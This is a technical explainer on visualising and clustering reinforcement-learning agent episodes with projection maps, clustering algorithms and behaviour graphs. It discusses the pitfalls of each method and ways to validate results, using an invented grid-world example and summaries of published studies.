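A map can also show each episode as a single point, placed according to its distances from the other episodes. Every episode then counts equally, but the map no longer shows where two episodes diverge.

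### Four projection methods

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. These directions become the map's two axes. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the original features, so an analyst can check which features an axis reflects. The analyst's main choice is how to scale the features.

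PCA also measures how much variance the two axes capture. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of projection methods, uses PCA to map the genomes of 3,450 people. The first two axes captured only 5.8% of the variance, and some groups that overlapped on the map were separate along the third axis. Overlap on a PCA map is therefore weak evidence that two states are alike.

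t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together. It converts the original distances into probabilities that point j is a neighbour of point i:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² ÷ 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² ÷ 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the points, and the sum covers every point k other than i. The program chooses each point's width σᵢ so that all points have the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which the user sets. A point with 30 equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of 30. On the map, the similarity of two points is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 + squared distance), and the program moves the points until these similarities match the original ones as closely as possible. Because the widths adapt to the data, a tight group and a loose one can look the same size.

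UMAP links each point to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the main setting. It then pulls linked points together and pushes randomly chosen unlinked points apart. The pull is stronger than in t-SNE, so groups are more compact and the gaps between them look cleaner.

De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. t-SNE best preserved local neighbourhoods, while PCA and an older method that preserves distances did best on the overall layout. One dataset came from 20,300 cells in developing brain tissue. These cells change gradually with age, but UMAP and especially t-SNE drew them as separate clusters. Episodes often change gradually too, so a gap in an episode's line may not reflect a sudden change in behaviour.

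PaCMAP, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, introduced, is meant to preserve both neighbourhoods and overall layout. It uses three kinds of pairs:

- **Near pairs** join a point to its nearest neighbours. Their number is the main setting.
- **Mid-near pairs** join it to points that are moderately close. For each pair, the program draws six points at random and takes the second closest.
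- **Further pairs** join it to randomly chosen points that are not its neighbours.

With ten near pairs per point, the default ratios give five mid-near pairs and 20 further pairs. The program pulls the near and mid-near pairs together and pushes the further pairs apart. It changes the weights as it goes:

| Iterations | Near pairs | Mid-near pairs | Further pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2 | falls from 1,000 to 3 | 1 |
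| 101–200 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 201–450 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

PaCMAP weights mid-near pairs heavily early on to set the overall layout, then refines the neighbourhoods in the last stage. On a three-dimensional model of a mammoth, t-SNE produced false clusters, while PaCMAP kept both the animal's overall shape and details such as its toes. This result is encouraging, but the method's inventors ran the test. The mammoth maps could also be checked against the animal's known shape, whereas the correct map of an agent's episodes is unknown.

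| Method | Designed to preserve | Main setting | What not to read from the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | the directions of greatest variation | scaling of the features | similarity from overlap |
| t-SNE | each point's neighbours | perplexity | size of groups, width of gaps, how extreme an outlier is |
| UMAP | each point's neighbours | number of neighbours | strength of separation from clean gaps |
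| PaCMAP | neighbours and overall layout | number of near pairs | exact distances |

### Why all the episodes need one projection

All the episodes in a comparison should go into a single fit. If an analyst maps the invented successes and failures separately, the near room may appear on the left of one map and on the right of the other. Positions would then mean different things on the two maps, and comparing the lines would be pointless.

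PCA gives a formula that can place new episodes on an existing map. But if an analyst fits it only to the short successes, in which the agent never enters the far room, movement in that room may hardly show on the map. The standard versions of the other three methods only arrange the points they are given, and de Bodt and colleagues note that adding new data to such maps is not straightforward.

A map comparing two agents should use shared features that describe the environment. Each network has its own encoding, so a joint map of activations could separate the agents even if they behave identically.

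### The first maps of Atari agents

In 2015, the researchers who developed the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns Q-values from game images, used t-SNE to map the network's activations. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, turned such maps into a method for studying how an agent plays:

1. Record 120,000 game states, with the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer for each.
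2. Reduce the 512 numbers to 50 with PCA, then to two or three with t-SNE.
3. Colour the points by estimated value, time or hand-made features, such as the number of bricks left.
4. Draw arrows from each state to the next.
5. Click on points to see the game images behind them, and name the clusters.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. One good strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball bounces around above the wall. The map had three clusters in which the agent was digging on the left. All the arrows from these clusters to those with an open tunnel passed through one small region, where the agent finished the tunnel. Colouring the map by time revealed a problem similar to the circling in the invented example. With few bricks left, the agent kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting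 any bricks.

One cluster came from a bug that let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, similar to those of other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned about the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. That is plausible, but a ball above the bricks looks much the same however it got there, so the network could have given these states high values based on the pixels alone.

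Their Pac-Man analysis has better support. On the map, the agent appeared to collect four bonus items in a fixed order, starting at the bottom left. The researchers then plotted when it collected each one, which confirmed the order independently of the map.

In the submarine game Seaquest, states in which the agent had picked up a diver formed their own clusters, but the network did not give them higher values. Separation on a map of activations shows that the network distinguishes two situations, but not how that distinction affects the agent's choices.

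### Learning the map during training

Atari games reuse the same scenes, so states may cluster only because their images look alike. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) therefore used four games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically, in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2025 as *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*.

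They also objected that t-SNE maps are unstable. A map of about 25,000 states from the game CoinRun changed drastically when they used only half the states or changed the random seed. They instead trained a small network alongside the policy to produce a two-dimensional map. The network learns to keep the similarities between states on the map close to those in the policy's features. Eight reference points divide the map into clusters, and the policy receives the state's cluster number as an extra input.

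The learned map stayed the same when the researchers halved the data or changed the seed, because the trained network always puts a given state in the same place. An already fitted PCA projection would be just as stable. This stability doesn't show that the map is accurate or that retraining would produce a similar one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents naturally group states by meaning. However, the added network seems partly responsible, since their t-SNE map of an agent trained without it had no clear clusters. The method has to be used during training, so it cannot explain an agent already trained without it. Agents trained with the method scored about as well as ordinary ones.

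Fifteen people watched clips from three games, grouped by cluster, with ten people rating the clips from each game. They rated whether the clips in a cluster showed the same skill, whether they matched its description, and whether the skills helped them understand the agent. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. Nobody rated randomly grouped clips or clips grouped by another method, so it is hard to know how much of this approval was due to the clustering.

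The work includes one small intervention in Jumper, where the agent looks for a carrot using a radar and a distance bar. Some states in a cluster described as "touching the carrot below" had no carrot in view. The researchers erased the carrot from another state in this cluster, and the state stayed in the cluster. This suggests that the radar and the bar determine the cluster, although the test used only one image. The researchers did not test whether the agent would have acted differently without the carrot.

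### Thumbnails in ReLVis

*ReLVis* (Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019) draws each episode as a small line called a squiggle. It uses PCA to project the observations and updates the projection whenever a new log arrives, so episodes from different runs remain comparable. It can arrange the squiggles by episode number and reward, or use UMAP to place similar episodes together.

Saldanha and colleagues had 5,988 episodes from 16 training runs on a task in which the agent must swing a pendulum upright and balance it. By comparing squiggles and then watching videos, they found three successful strategies: swinging the pendulum up in one swing, doing so in two, and balancing it when it started upright. The double swing appeared earlier in training than the single one, which the average reward would not have shown. However, each observation of the pendulum has only three numbers, so a two-dimensional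 drawing loses little information. The researchers also demonstrated the tool themselves, without a user study.

For repetitive behaviour, the tool draws one cycle from the middle of the episode. In a hypothetical failure, the squiggle might show a single loop but not how often the agent repeated it or where it went wrong. The tool also hides squiggles that would overlap others, so users can't tell how many strategies there are from the number of squiggles.

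### Sequences in VISITOR

*VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) places the states of all the agents and training stages under study in one UMAP projection and joins each episode's states with a line. Selecting a point shows the game image, the action probabilities and the matching moment on a reward chart. Another view merges nearby states, bundles the lines between them, and highlights the points where lines split or join. In the invented grid, this view should highlight the mouth of the passage.

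Eight experts tested the tool on three Atari games over two rounds. Six took part in the first round. The researchers then revised the tool, and two of those six took part in the second round with two new experts.

| Task | Experts who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Find critical events in Breakout, such as breaking through the bricks | 8 of 8 |
| Notice narrow misses of the ball | 6 of 8 |
| Recognise that refilling oxygen was the key skill in Seaquest | 4 of 5 |
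| Recognise that refilling requires collecting divers | 2 of 5 |
| Explain why reward stopped rising in Ms. Pac-Man | 6 of 6 |

The experts' findings came only partly from the map. In the first round, they relied on the reward chart and the game images. They found the map hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming, and the researchers had to encourage them to use it. Two experts did first notice the oxygen refills on the map, where a distinctive pattern emerged as training progressed. The revised tool's view of splits and joins was more popular, with an average rating of 5.5 out of 7. No group did the tasks without a map, so the study can't show how much the map helped.

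### When long episodes fill the map

With one point per step, the failures make up 15% of the invented episodes but 750 of the map's 2,170 points, or 35%. They also affect the map's layout, because PCA fits its axes to all the points and each lap of circling adds more points.

One remedy is to sample 12 steps from each episode, which gives 1,200 points, 180 of them (15%) from failures. Random sampling is safer than sampling at regular intervals. An agent that turns left four times faces the same way as when it started, so sampling every fourth step could make it seem to stand still. With PCA, an analyst can instead keep every step and weight each one by 1 ÷ the length of its episode.

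Repeated states cause a further problem in t-SNE. Suppose the invented agent circles through ten states and the recording contains each of them 70 times. With a perplexity of 30, each point should have about 30 neighbours, but it already has 69 exact copies, so all the other states get essentially no weight. The circle can then break into ten separate clusters, although the agent moves from one to the next at every step. Removing exact duplicates before fitting prevents this, and the size of each point can still show how often the state occurred.

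### Patterns that come from the method

A smooth curve may look like purposeful behaviour, but PCA also produces one from pure chance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. They proved that, in a long walk with far more dimensions than steps, component k captures this share of the variance:

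6 ÷ (π²k²)

The first component captures about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%. At step t of n, the position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt ÷ n). Plotting the first two components against each other gives a parabolic arc, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. So neither an arc nor a high share of variance is evidence that the agent is heading for a goal.

They tested this with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. A 50-step episode with 512 activations per step has about the same ratio of steps to dimensions, so a map of that single episode could show the effect if the activations vary in many independent ways. The proof does not apply to the agent's position in a grid, which has only two dimensions.

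Lines can also look orderly simply because an agent usually moves only a little in one step, so consecutive states are alike and land close together whatever the agent is doing. In the Procgen game Ninja, Zhang and colleagues found that the probability of moving to a different cluster at the next step was 0.268 for a trained network and 0.271 for an untrained one, so staying in the same cluster was not a sign of learning. In FruitBot, however, training reduced the probability from 0.283 to 0.108.

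Clusters on a t-SNE map also need caution, because clusters that look distinct may be only weakly separated in the data. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE can recover clusters that are well separated in the data. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that strongly and very weakly separated data can produce exactly the same map.

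Their proof uses the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves p(j|i) unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, exp(−C ÷ 2σᵢ²). In an invented example, two clusters have squared distances of 1 within each cluster and 9 between them, so points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same one. After adding 1,000 to each squared distance, the distances are about 31.64 and 31.76, a difference of 0.4%, but t-SNE draws the same two clusters.

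t-SNE may reveal a real but faint grouping by filtering out random noise, which in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. The order of each point's neighbours also stays the same. However, the map can't show whether the separation is large enough to matter.

t-SNE can also hide rare cases. Bergam and colleagues proved that no finished t-SNE map can show a point extremely far from all the others, however extreme it is in the data. They mapped 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. Someone looking for a single bizarre episode should therefore not rely on t-SNE.

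In another test, adding one point at the centre of 400 others in 2,000 dimensions destroyed two clear clusters. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point, but in the researchers' preliminary experiments it also produced similar maps for strongly and weakly separated data.

### Checking a map

Several checks can expose these problems:

1. **Repeat the fit.** Use different seeds and starting layouts, and leave out some episodes each time. If every fit starts from the same PCA layout, agreement between them is less informative.
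2. **Change the main setting.** For t-SNE, this could mean perplexities of 10, 30 and 100. A group that appears at only one setting needs other evidence.
3. **Shuffle the data.** Shuffle each feature separately across all the steps, which destroys the relationships between features, and fit the map again. If similar clusters appear, they are not evidence of such relationships.
4. **Add a random agent.** Include its episodes in the fit. If its lines are as smooth as the trained agent's, smoothness says nothing about skill.
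5. **Check neighbours in the original space.** Find a point's ten nearest neighbours on the map and count how many were among its ten nearest in the data. If the average is six, four out of ten neighbours on the map are misleading.

Separation also needs checking in the original space. The silhouette score compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

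(b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

It is close to 1 when clusters are well separated and close to 0 when they are barely separated. In the invented two-cluster example, adding the constant lowers it from 0.67 to 0.004, although the t-SNE maps are identical.

De Bodt and colleagues treat maps as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Suppose the invented failures form an island that passes all these checks. The map shows that they differ from the other episodes, but an analyst would still have to look up the episode identifiers to count them. The map also can't show whether the door's colour or the key's position caused the failures.

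The five red-door successes are more informative. Their lines start where the failures' lines do and separate from them at the mouth of the passage. This identifies a step from which to restart the episode and try a different action, but it doesn't prove that the choice made there decided the outcome.

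## Grouping episodes and parts of episodes by behaviour

The viewer of a map has to judge where one group ends and the next begins, whereas a clustering algorithm sets the boundaries by a fixed rule. An analyst can then count the members of each cluster and look up their episode identifiers. However, many clustering algorithms divide any data into groups, even when the data have no distinct groups.

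### What to group

An analyst can cluster single states, segments or whole episodes.

| Unit | What clusters could show in the invented grid | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| States | situations, such as being in the near room without the key | the order of events |
| Segments | behaviours that fill part of an episode, such as circling | anything that the cuts between segments break up |
| Whole episodes | kinds of run, such as short successes, and how common each is | behaviours shared by episodes that otherwise differ |

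State clusters can cover a whole recording or only the near future. Saulières describes a method that groups the states the policy could reach from a given state within a set number of steps. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) instead looks for phases by clustering features of how foraging agents move, to see how their movement changes over time and with the demands of the task.

*Trajectory Clustering*, by Lee, Han and Whang, argues for clustering segments of paths rather than whole paths. In its example, five paths run side by side before diverging, and clustering whole paths would miss the stretch they share. In the invented grid, all 85 successes end with the agent carrying the key to the door and walking to the goal, but clustering whole episodes would probably separate short successes from long ones. Some methods that trace a behaviour back to training data also use segments.

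### Three ways to form clusters

The k-means algorithm needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It places k centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

Σ (distance from each item to the centre of its cluster)²

Suppose an analyst clusters the 100 invented episodes by length into two groups. Separating the successes from the failures gives a total of 4,518, while grouping the long successes with the failures gives 4,538. The first grouping is slightly better because its total is lower. If the analyst leaves out one failure, the totals become 4,518 and 4,344, so the better grouping now puts the long successes with the failures.

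Hierarchical clustering starts with every episode in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The merges form a tree, which the analyst cuts at a chosen distance to get the final clusters. This method needs only the distances between episodes, so it works with dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance measure that allows for differences in speed. k-means has to average the episodes in each cluster, which is awkward when they differ in length.

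Density clustering groups items that lie in crowded regions. In DBSCAN, the user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. Items with enough neighbours within the radius form the core of a cluster, other items within the radius of a core item form its border, and the rest count as noise. HDBSCAN, a variant, uses many radii, so its main setting is the minimum cluster size.

### Choosing the number of clusters

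Analysts often try several numbers of clusters and keep the one with the highest silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters. Grouping the invented episodes into three clusters by length would give a perfect score of 1, because all the episodes in each cluster have the same length. But the score measures separation only in the features the analyst chose, so it would not reflect that the 28-step cluster mixes detours with necessary trips.

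In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) recorded simulated robots in five tasks, each with a known number of policies. They ran k-means with 3, 6 and 12 clusters. The number of clusters with the highest silhouette score matched the number of policies in only two tasks. They chose their own method's settings by looking for groupings that stayed stable as the level of detail changed.

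Hierarchical clustering doesn't require choosing the number of clusters, but it still requires choosing a level of detail. In *Learning from the Test*, He and colleagues trained a rival on an agent's own logs, then searched for starting states from which the rival earned more reward than the agent. They clustered the original agent's episodes from these starting states, using dynamic time warping (DTW) to compare the sequences of states. They cut each cluster tree at 10%, 20% and 30% of the distance at which the last two clusters merged.

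| Task | Episodes | Clusters, 10% cut | 20% cut | 30% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 3,752 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| CartPole | 106 | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

All the figures are averages over five runs. He et al. treat each cluster as a behavioural pattern. This is reasonable for Mountain Car, where the number of clusters stays between three and four. For Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the 10% cut leaves almost every episode in its own cluster, so the clusters do not summarise the episodes.

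They attribute the differences between tasks to the number of dimensions in the state and, for Mountain Car, also to its few actions. DTW may also contribute, since it adds up small differences in joint angles over as many as 1,000 steps. A single very unusual episode can also raise the final merging distance, which raises every cut and merges groups that were separate before.

He and colleagues counted any start from which the rival scored higher, even slightly, so these episodes were not necessarily failures in the everyday sense. The clusters describe how the agent moved in those episodes, but not which part of the movement lost reward.

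### Why overlapping windows mislead

To cluster segments, a program first has to cut them. A tempting method is to slide a window along the episode one step at a time and cluster every window. A series of m steps has m − w + 1 windows of length w, and neighbouring windows are almost identical. Keogh and Lin warned two decades ago that k-means often returns very different centres each time it runs on such windows. Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows*, explain three ways in which this goes wrong:

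- **Short windows give flat centres.** They clustered 100-day windows from 42 years of Apple's share price, on a logarithmic scale. All ten centres were nearly flat lines, so the clusters sorted windows by price level and showed nothing about typical rises and falls.
- **Windows that match a repeating pattern can give sine waves.** They joined 30 artificial series of 128 steps end to end and used windows of 128 steps. All three centres looked like sine waves, although none of the original series did. The windows were roughly shifted copies of one another, so shifting all the centres would have fitted the data about as well.
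- **Long windows give blocks of time.** In a random walk, the average squared distance between two windows is w times the gap between their starting points. The cheapest clusters on average are therefore equal blocks of consecutive windows.

Long windows are especially likely to make an episode appear to have phases when it has none. A 50-step episode has 21 overlapping windows of 30 steps. If the recorded feature drifts at random, three clusters will tend to contain the first seven windows, the middle seven and the last seven. An analyst could easily label these exploration, transition and exploitation. To check whether the phases are meaningful, the analyst can run the same procedure on a random walk of the same length and see whether similar phases appear.

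The problem also affects comparisons between agents. Chen's *Useful Clustering Outcomes from Meaningful Time Series Clustering* summarises an earlier finding that windows from quite different series can produce indistinguishable clusters.

One remedy is to forbid matches between overlapping windows, as *Finding Motif Sets in Time Series* (2014) does. Another is to leave some steps unclustered, which *Time Series Epenthesis*, by Rakthanmanon, Keogh and colleagues, recommends for continuous recordings. In the invented grid, it would be simpler to cut at events, such as entering a room, picking up the key or opening the door, so that each step belongs to one segment.

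### How TRACLUS cuts and groups paths

Robots and vehicles often have no such clear events. Lee and colleagues' method, TRACLUS, cuts a path where its direction changes sharply and replaces each piece with a straight line. More cuts follow the path more closely but produce more pieces. To balance the two, the program minimises a cost in bits:

Σ log₂(length of each line) + Σ [ log₂(perpendicular distance) + log₂(angle distance) ]

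The distances measure how far the original steps lie from the line that replaces them. Finding the best set of cuts would take too long, so the program extends each line until it would score worse than keeping the original steps.

TRACLUS then measures the distance between every two lines by adding three parts:

- The perpendicular distance is (a² + b²) ÷ (a + b), where a and b are the distances from the two ends of the shorter line to the longer one.
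- The parallel distance measures how far the shorter line is from the nearer end of the longer one, along the longer line.
- The angle distance is the length of the shorter line times the sine of the angle between them, or its full length if the angle is 90 degrees or more.

Suppose one line runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0) and another from (2, 1) to (6, 1). The perpendicular distance is 1, the parallel distance is 2 and the angle distance is 0, for a total of 3. If the second line runs the opposite way, the angle distance rises to 4 and the total to 7. An agent entering the passage would therefore count as behaving differently from one leaving it.

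Finally, TRACLUS groups the lines with a version of DBSCAN. Different parts of one episode can end up in different clusters.

### Finding faults in a Mountain Car policy

*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) applied TRACLUS to the internal activations of a policy network. The task was Mountain Car, in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The car doesn't have enough energy to climb directly, so it must first roll back up the left-hand hill. Remman and Lekkas changed the reward to −1 for each step and 100 at the goal, so a higher return always means a faster arrival.

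1. They chose 100 starting states from an even grid of positions and velocities, and ran the policy from each until the car reached the goal. They used the policy's average action instead of a random draw, so each start always gave the same episode.
2. At every step, they recorded the 64 activations of the network's second-to-last layer.
3. They reduced these to 13 numbers with PaCMAP, the projection meant to preserve both neighbourhoods and overall layout. They chose 13 because that many principal components captured over 99.9% of the variance, a threshold they set by trial and error.
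4. TRACLUS cut the 13-dimensional paths into line segments and grouped them.
5. The program moved the many "noise" segments into clusters.
6. They plotted the clusters by the car's position and velocity, and described what the car was doing in some of them.

In step 5, the program assigned each noise segment to the cluster whose nearest segments had the lowest average distance from it. It repeated this with the enlarged clusters until no segment changed cluster. Every segment then had a cluster, but the clusters no longer distinguished segments that resembled no others from typical ones.

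Clustering the 64 activations directly gave 17 clusters, while clustering the 13 reduced numbers gave 42. Remman and Lekkas preferred the 42. One of the 17 contained at least three kinds of behaviour: accelerating right while moving right, accelerating left while moving right, and accelerating left while moving left. But smaller clusters tend to be more uniform whatever the method, so a fairer test would compare the two versions with equal numbers of clusters. PaCMAP also doesn't preserve exact distances, which TRACLUS relies on.

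Remman and Lekkas then looked at the region where the car has barely enough energy to climb directly. In one episode, starting at position −0.35 with a velocity of 0.028, the car accelerated towards the goal, then turned back to gain more energy. Another episode began at rest at −0.7, in a cluster where the policy switches the direction of acceleration. They changed the opening actions by hand and reran both episodes.

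| Start | Correction | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position −0.35, velocity 0.028 | full acceleration left for one step | 17 | 22 |
| Position −0.7, velocity 0 | full acceleration right for three steps | 37 | 41 |

The car arrived five steps sooner in one case and four in the other. Nothing else differed between the original runs and the re-runs, and neither the task nor the policy had any randomness, so the new actions caused the gains. The clusters only helped Remman and Lekkas decide where to look for faults, and they acknowledge that someone who knew the task could have found these faults without clustering.

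They conclude that the policy had misunderstood the environment in these regions. The corrections show that better actions existed, but not why the network chose worse ones. Two hand-picked starts also can't show whether the same changes would help throughout each region. Because the starts came from an even grid, a cluster's size doesn't indicate how common its behaviour is in normal use.

### Twelve groups where the designers expected six

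Clusters can also differ from the labels researchers expect them to match. Mone and colleagues used the Reacher task, in which a two-jointed robot arm moves its tip to one of six goals. They trained one policy for each goal and recorded 100 episodes from each policy. Their program did not receive the goals or the number of groups.

The program trained a network to give each episode an embedding. During training, the network processed each episode twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random each time. It learned to place the two embeddings of the same episode closer together and those of different episodes further apart. The program then linked each episode to its nearest neighbours and looked for closely connected groups.

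It found 12 groups, two for each goal. Mone and colleagues examined the arm's joints and found that the two groups differed in the direction the elbow bent. For one goal, the average elbow angle was −0.92 radians in one group and +1.96 in the other.

The clusters scored 0.63 against the six goals on the adjusted Rand index, a common measure of how well two groupings agree on which pairs of episodes belong together, where about 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This score need not mean that the clustering partly failed, because a clean split of each goal by elbow direction would produce about the same score. Splitting six groups of 100 exactly in half would give 0.62, even though no cluster would contain more than one goal. Having 12 clusters does not by itself explain the result, since k-means scored only 0.21 when it divided the original trajectories into 12 clusters.

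Whether the extra groups are an error depends on what the groups are used for. Merging each pair makes sense for finding out which goal the arm reached, but someone who has to keep a shelf clear of the elbow needs all 12 groups. The reward measured only how close the tip was to the goal, so the designers had no reason to define the elbow's direction as a separate behaviour.

This defence does not apply to every extra cluster. When Mone and colleagues later added new behaviours to their recordings, the method found too many groups in two other tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Walker2D, it divided the new behaviour into one large cluster and one small one. An analyst who examines enough joints will probably find some difference between any two clusters, so a split is more convincing if the same difference appears in new episodes, as the difference in the elbow's direction could.

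### How much clusters reveal about success

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested how much information about success remains after clustering. They ran three language models on three sets of tasks: customer service, function calling (in which a model operates software through commands) and medical diagnosis. They kept only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and recorded 50 runs of each.

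One method turned every action and every response from the environment into an embedding, then represented each run in three ways. The first was the average of the run's embeddings. The second used HDBSCAN to cluster the steps from all runs of a task, so each run became a sequence of cluster numbers. The third came from a network trained on other tasks to separate successful runs from failed ones.

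They used about 33 labelled runs of a task to predict the outcomes of the rest. Each score below is the probability that a successful run ranks above a failed one (0.5 is chance), averaged over the three language models.

| Tasks | Average of steps | Clusters visited | Clusters and their order in pairs | Learned representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
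| Function calling | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Replacing each step with a cluster number lost little information in customer service and function calling, and a person can inspect the result. The order of the clusters added almost no information. Sequences of five clusters did slightly worse than pairs in all three sets of tasks, perhaps because 33 runs contain too few examples of each sequence.

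The scores for clusters may be a little optimistic because HDBSCAN formed the clusters using steps from the test runs, though not their outcomes. Steps from a new run would have to be assigned to existing clusters.

A recording of a medical diagnosis task can omit much of how the model reached its answer, because the model can often name the illness from its own medical knowledge, whatever it learned from the patient. When Gill and colleagues prevented the models from ordering tests, they found no confirmed drop in success on 62% to 83% of the cases, depending on the model. Even after they excluded those cases from the comparison, outcomes were still harder to predict than in the other tasks. They also removed the final step of every run because it contained the diagnosis.

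### How rare behaviours disappear

A minimum cluster size limits what an analyst can find. Gill and colleagues required at least five steps per cluster. If the same minimum applied to whole episodes, the five red-door successes in the invented grid would be just enough to form a cluster. A behaviour that occurs once in 100 episodes would not, and at that rate an analyst would need 500 episodes to expect five examples.

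Methods differ in how they handle steps or episodes that fit no cluster. Gill and colleagues put all unassigned steps into a single outlier group, which may combine several unrelated rare events. Remman and Lekkas moved theirs into the nearest cluster. k-means has no noise category, so it assigns every episode to a cluster. All three choices are convenient for prediction or visualisation, but they can hide the episodes that most need attention. It is safer to list the unassigned cases separately and watch some of them.

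Uneven group sizes are a problem even when no behaviour is extremely rare. Mone and colleagues warn that their graph method becomes less reliable as the number of episodes per behaviour becomes more uneven. Recording extra episodes from the rare situations helps, as long as the analyst estimates frequencies from the original sample.

### Checking the clusters

Resampling the episodes tests whether the clusters are stable. An analyst can draw 100 episodes from the recording at random, allowing repeats, cluster them again, and compare the result with the original using the adjusted Rand index, repeating the process many times. With two clusters by length, the invented long successes would switch clusters in roughly half of the draws. The analyst should resample whole episodes, because neighbouring steps are so alike that a random sample of steps would make almost any clustering look stable.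 Stability is only a minimum requirement, since clusters based on wall colour could pass this test perfectly.

**Have two people name the clusters blind.** Each person watches a random selection of clips from every cluster, without seeing its statistics or the other person's names, and describes what the clips have in common. Each then sorts new clips using the other's descriptions. With four equally common clusters, guessing would be right 25% of the time. If a person sorts 70% correctly, that is 60% of the possible improvement over guessing:

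(0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

Some of the groups should be random, to show how readily people find a theme in unrelated clips. Mone and colleagues acknowledge that their own groups still need a user study.

To test the clusters on new episodes, an analyst can keep them fixed, record another 100 episodes and assign each to its nearest cluster. Each cluster's share of the episodes should be similar to its original share. The clusters should also predict something about the new episodes that the analyst didn't use to form them. Predicting failure from clusters based on length would be circular, because every failure in the invented example lasts 50 steps.

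The prediction also needs a simple baseline for comparison. In the invented grid, predicting failure whenever the door is red would be right in 95 of the 100 episodes. Predictions from clusters based on the first ten steps would have to be right more often than that to show that the agent's early movements add information beyond the door's colour.

### Why a cluster is not a cause

A cluster contains episodes or parts of episodes that are similar in the chosen features. Saying that the invented agent failed because its episode is in the circling cluster only repeats that the agent circled. The cluster also can't separate the effect of the red door from that of the distant key.

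Behaviour in a cluster that predicts failure may also be a consequence of that failure. Suppose a customer-service agent often apologises after making a mistake. A cluster of apologies would predict failure well, but preventing the apologies wouldn't correct the mistakes. Gill and colleagues used a version of their learned representation to stop 45% of customer-service runs early and predict their outcomes with 84% accuracy, but behaviour that predicts failure early can still result from something that happened earlier.

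Clusters are more useful for measuring the effect of an intervention. Rachum and colleagues accept any number computed from a policy as a measure of behaviour, so the share of episodes in the circling cluster would count as one. An analyst could fix the cluster's definition, run new episodes with a blue door and a distant key, and check whether that share stays near 75%.

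## Combining many episodes into one graph

A cluster's size shows how common a behaviour is, but not what the agent did before or after it. A behaviour graph adds this order. Its nodes are clusters of segments, and its arrows show how often one behaviour follows another across all the episodes. The graph can fit hundreds of episodes on one page, but merging them can create paths that no single episode followed.

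### How to build a behaviour graph

Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Graphs*, build such graphs from recordings of robots:

1. Turn every step into an embedding, normally the output of the part of the policy network that processes observations.
2. Slide a window along each episode and average the embeddings inside it, to smooth out noise.
3. Project the windows from all the episodes together, by default with UMAP.
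4. Cluster the projected windows with k-means. Each cluster counts as one behaviour.
5. Merge consecutive windows from the same cluster into one segment, so that each episode becomes a short list of behaviours.
6. Add nodes for the start, success and failure, and count how often each node follows another.
7. Give a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) sample images from each cluster and ask for captions. In a second pass, the model checks that the captions make sense together.

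The policies in these recordings learned by imitating human demonstrations, not from rewards. The method also applies to reinforcement learning because it needs only recorded episodes, an embedding of each step and a label of success or failure. If a task has no clear success, the analyst must choose a cut-off, such as a minimum return. Bauer and colleagues did not test whether people find graphs of reinforcement learning agents equally useful.

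### Reading the arrows and nodes

The transition probability from node u to node v is the share of all departures from u that lead to v:

w(u → v) = count(u → v) ÷ count of all transitions out of u

A node's success rate is the share of the episodes visiting it that ended in success:

success rate(c) = successful episodes that visited c ÷ all episodes that visited c

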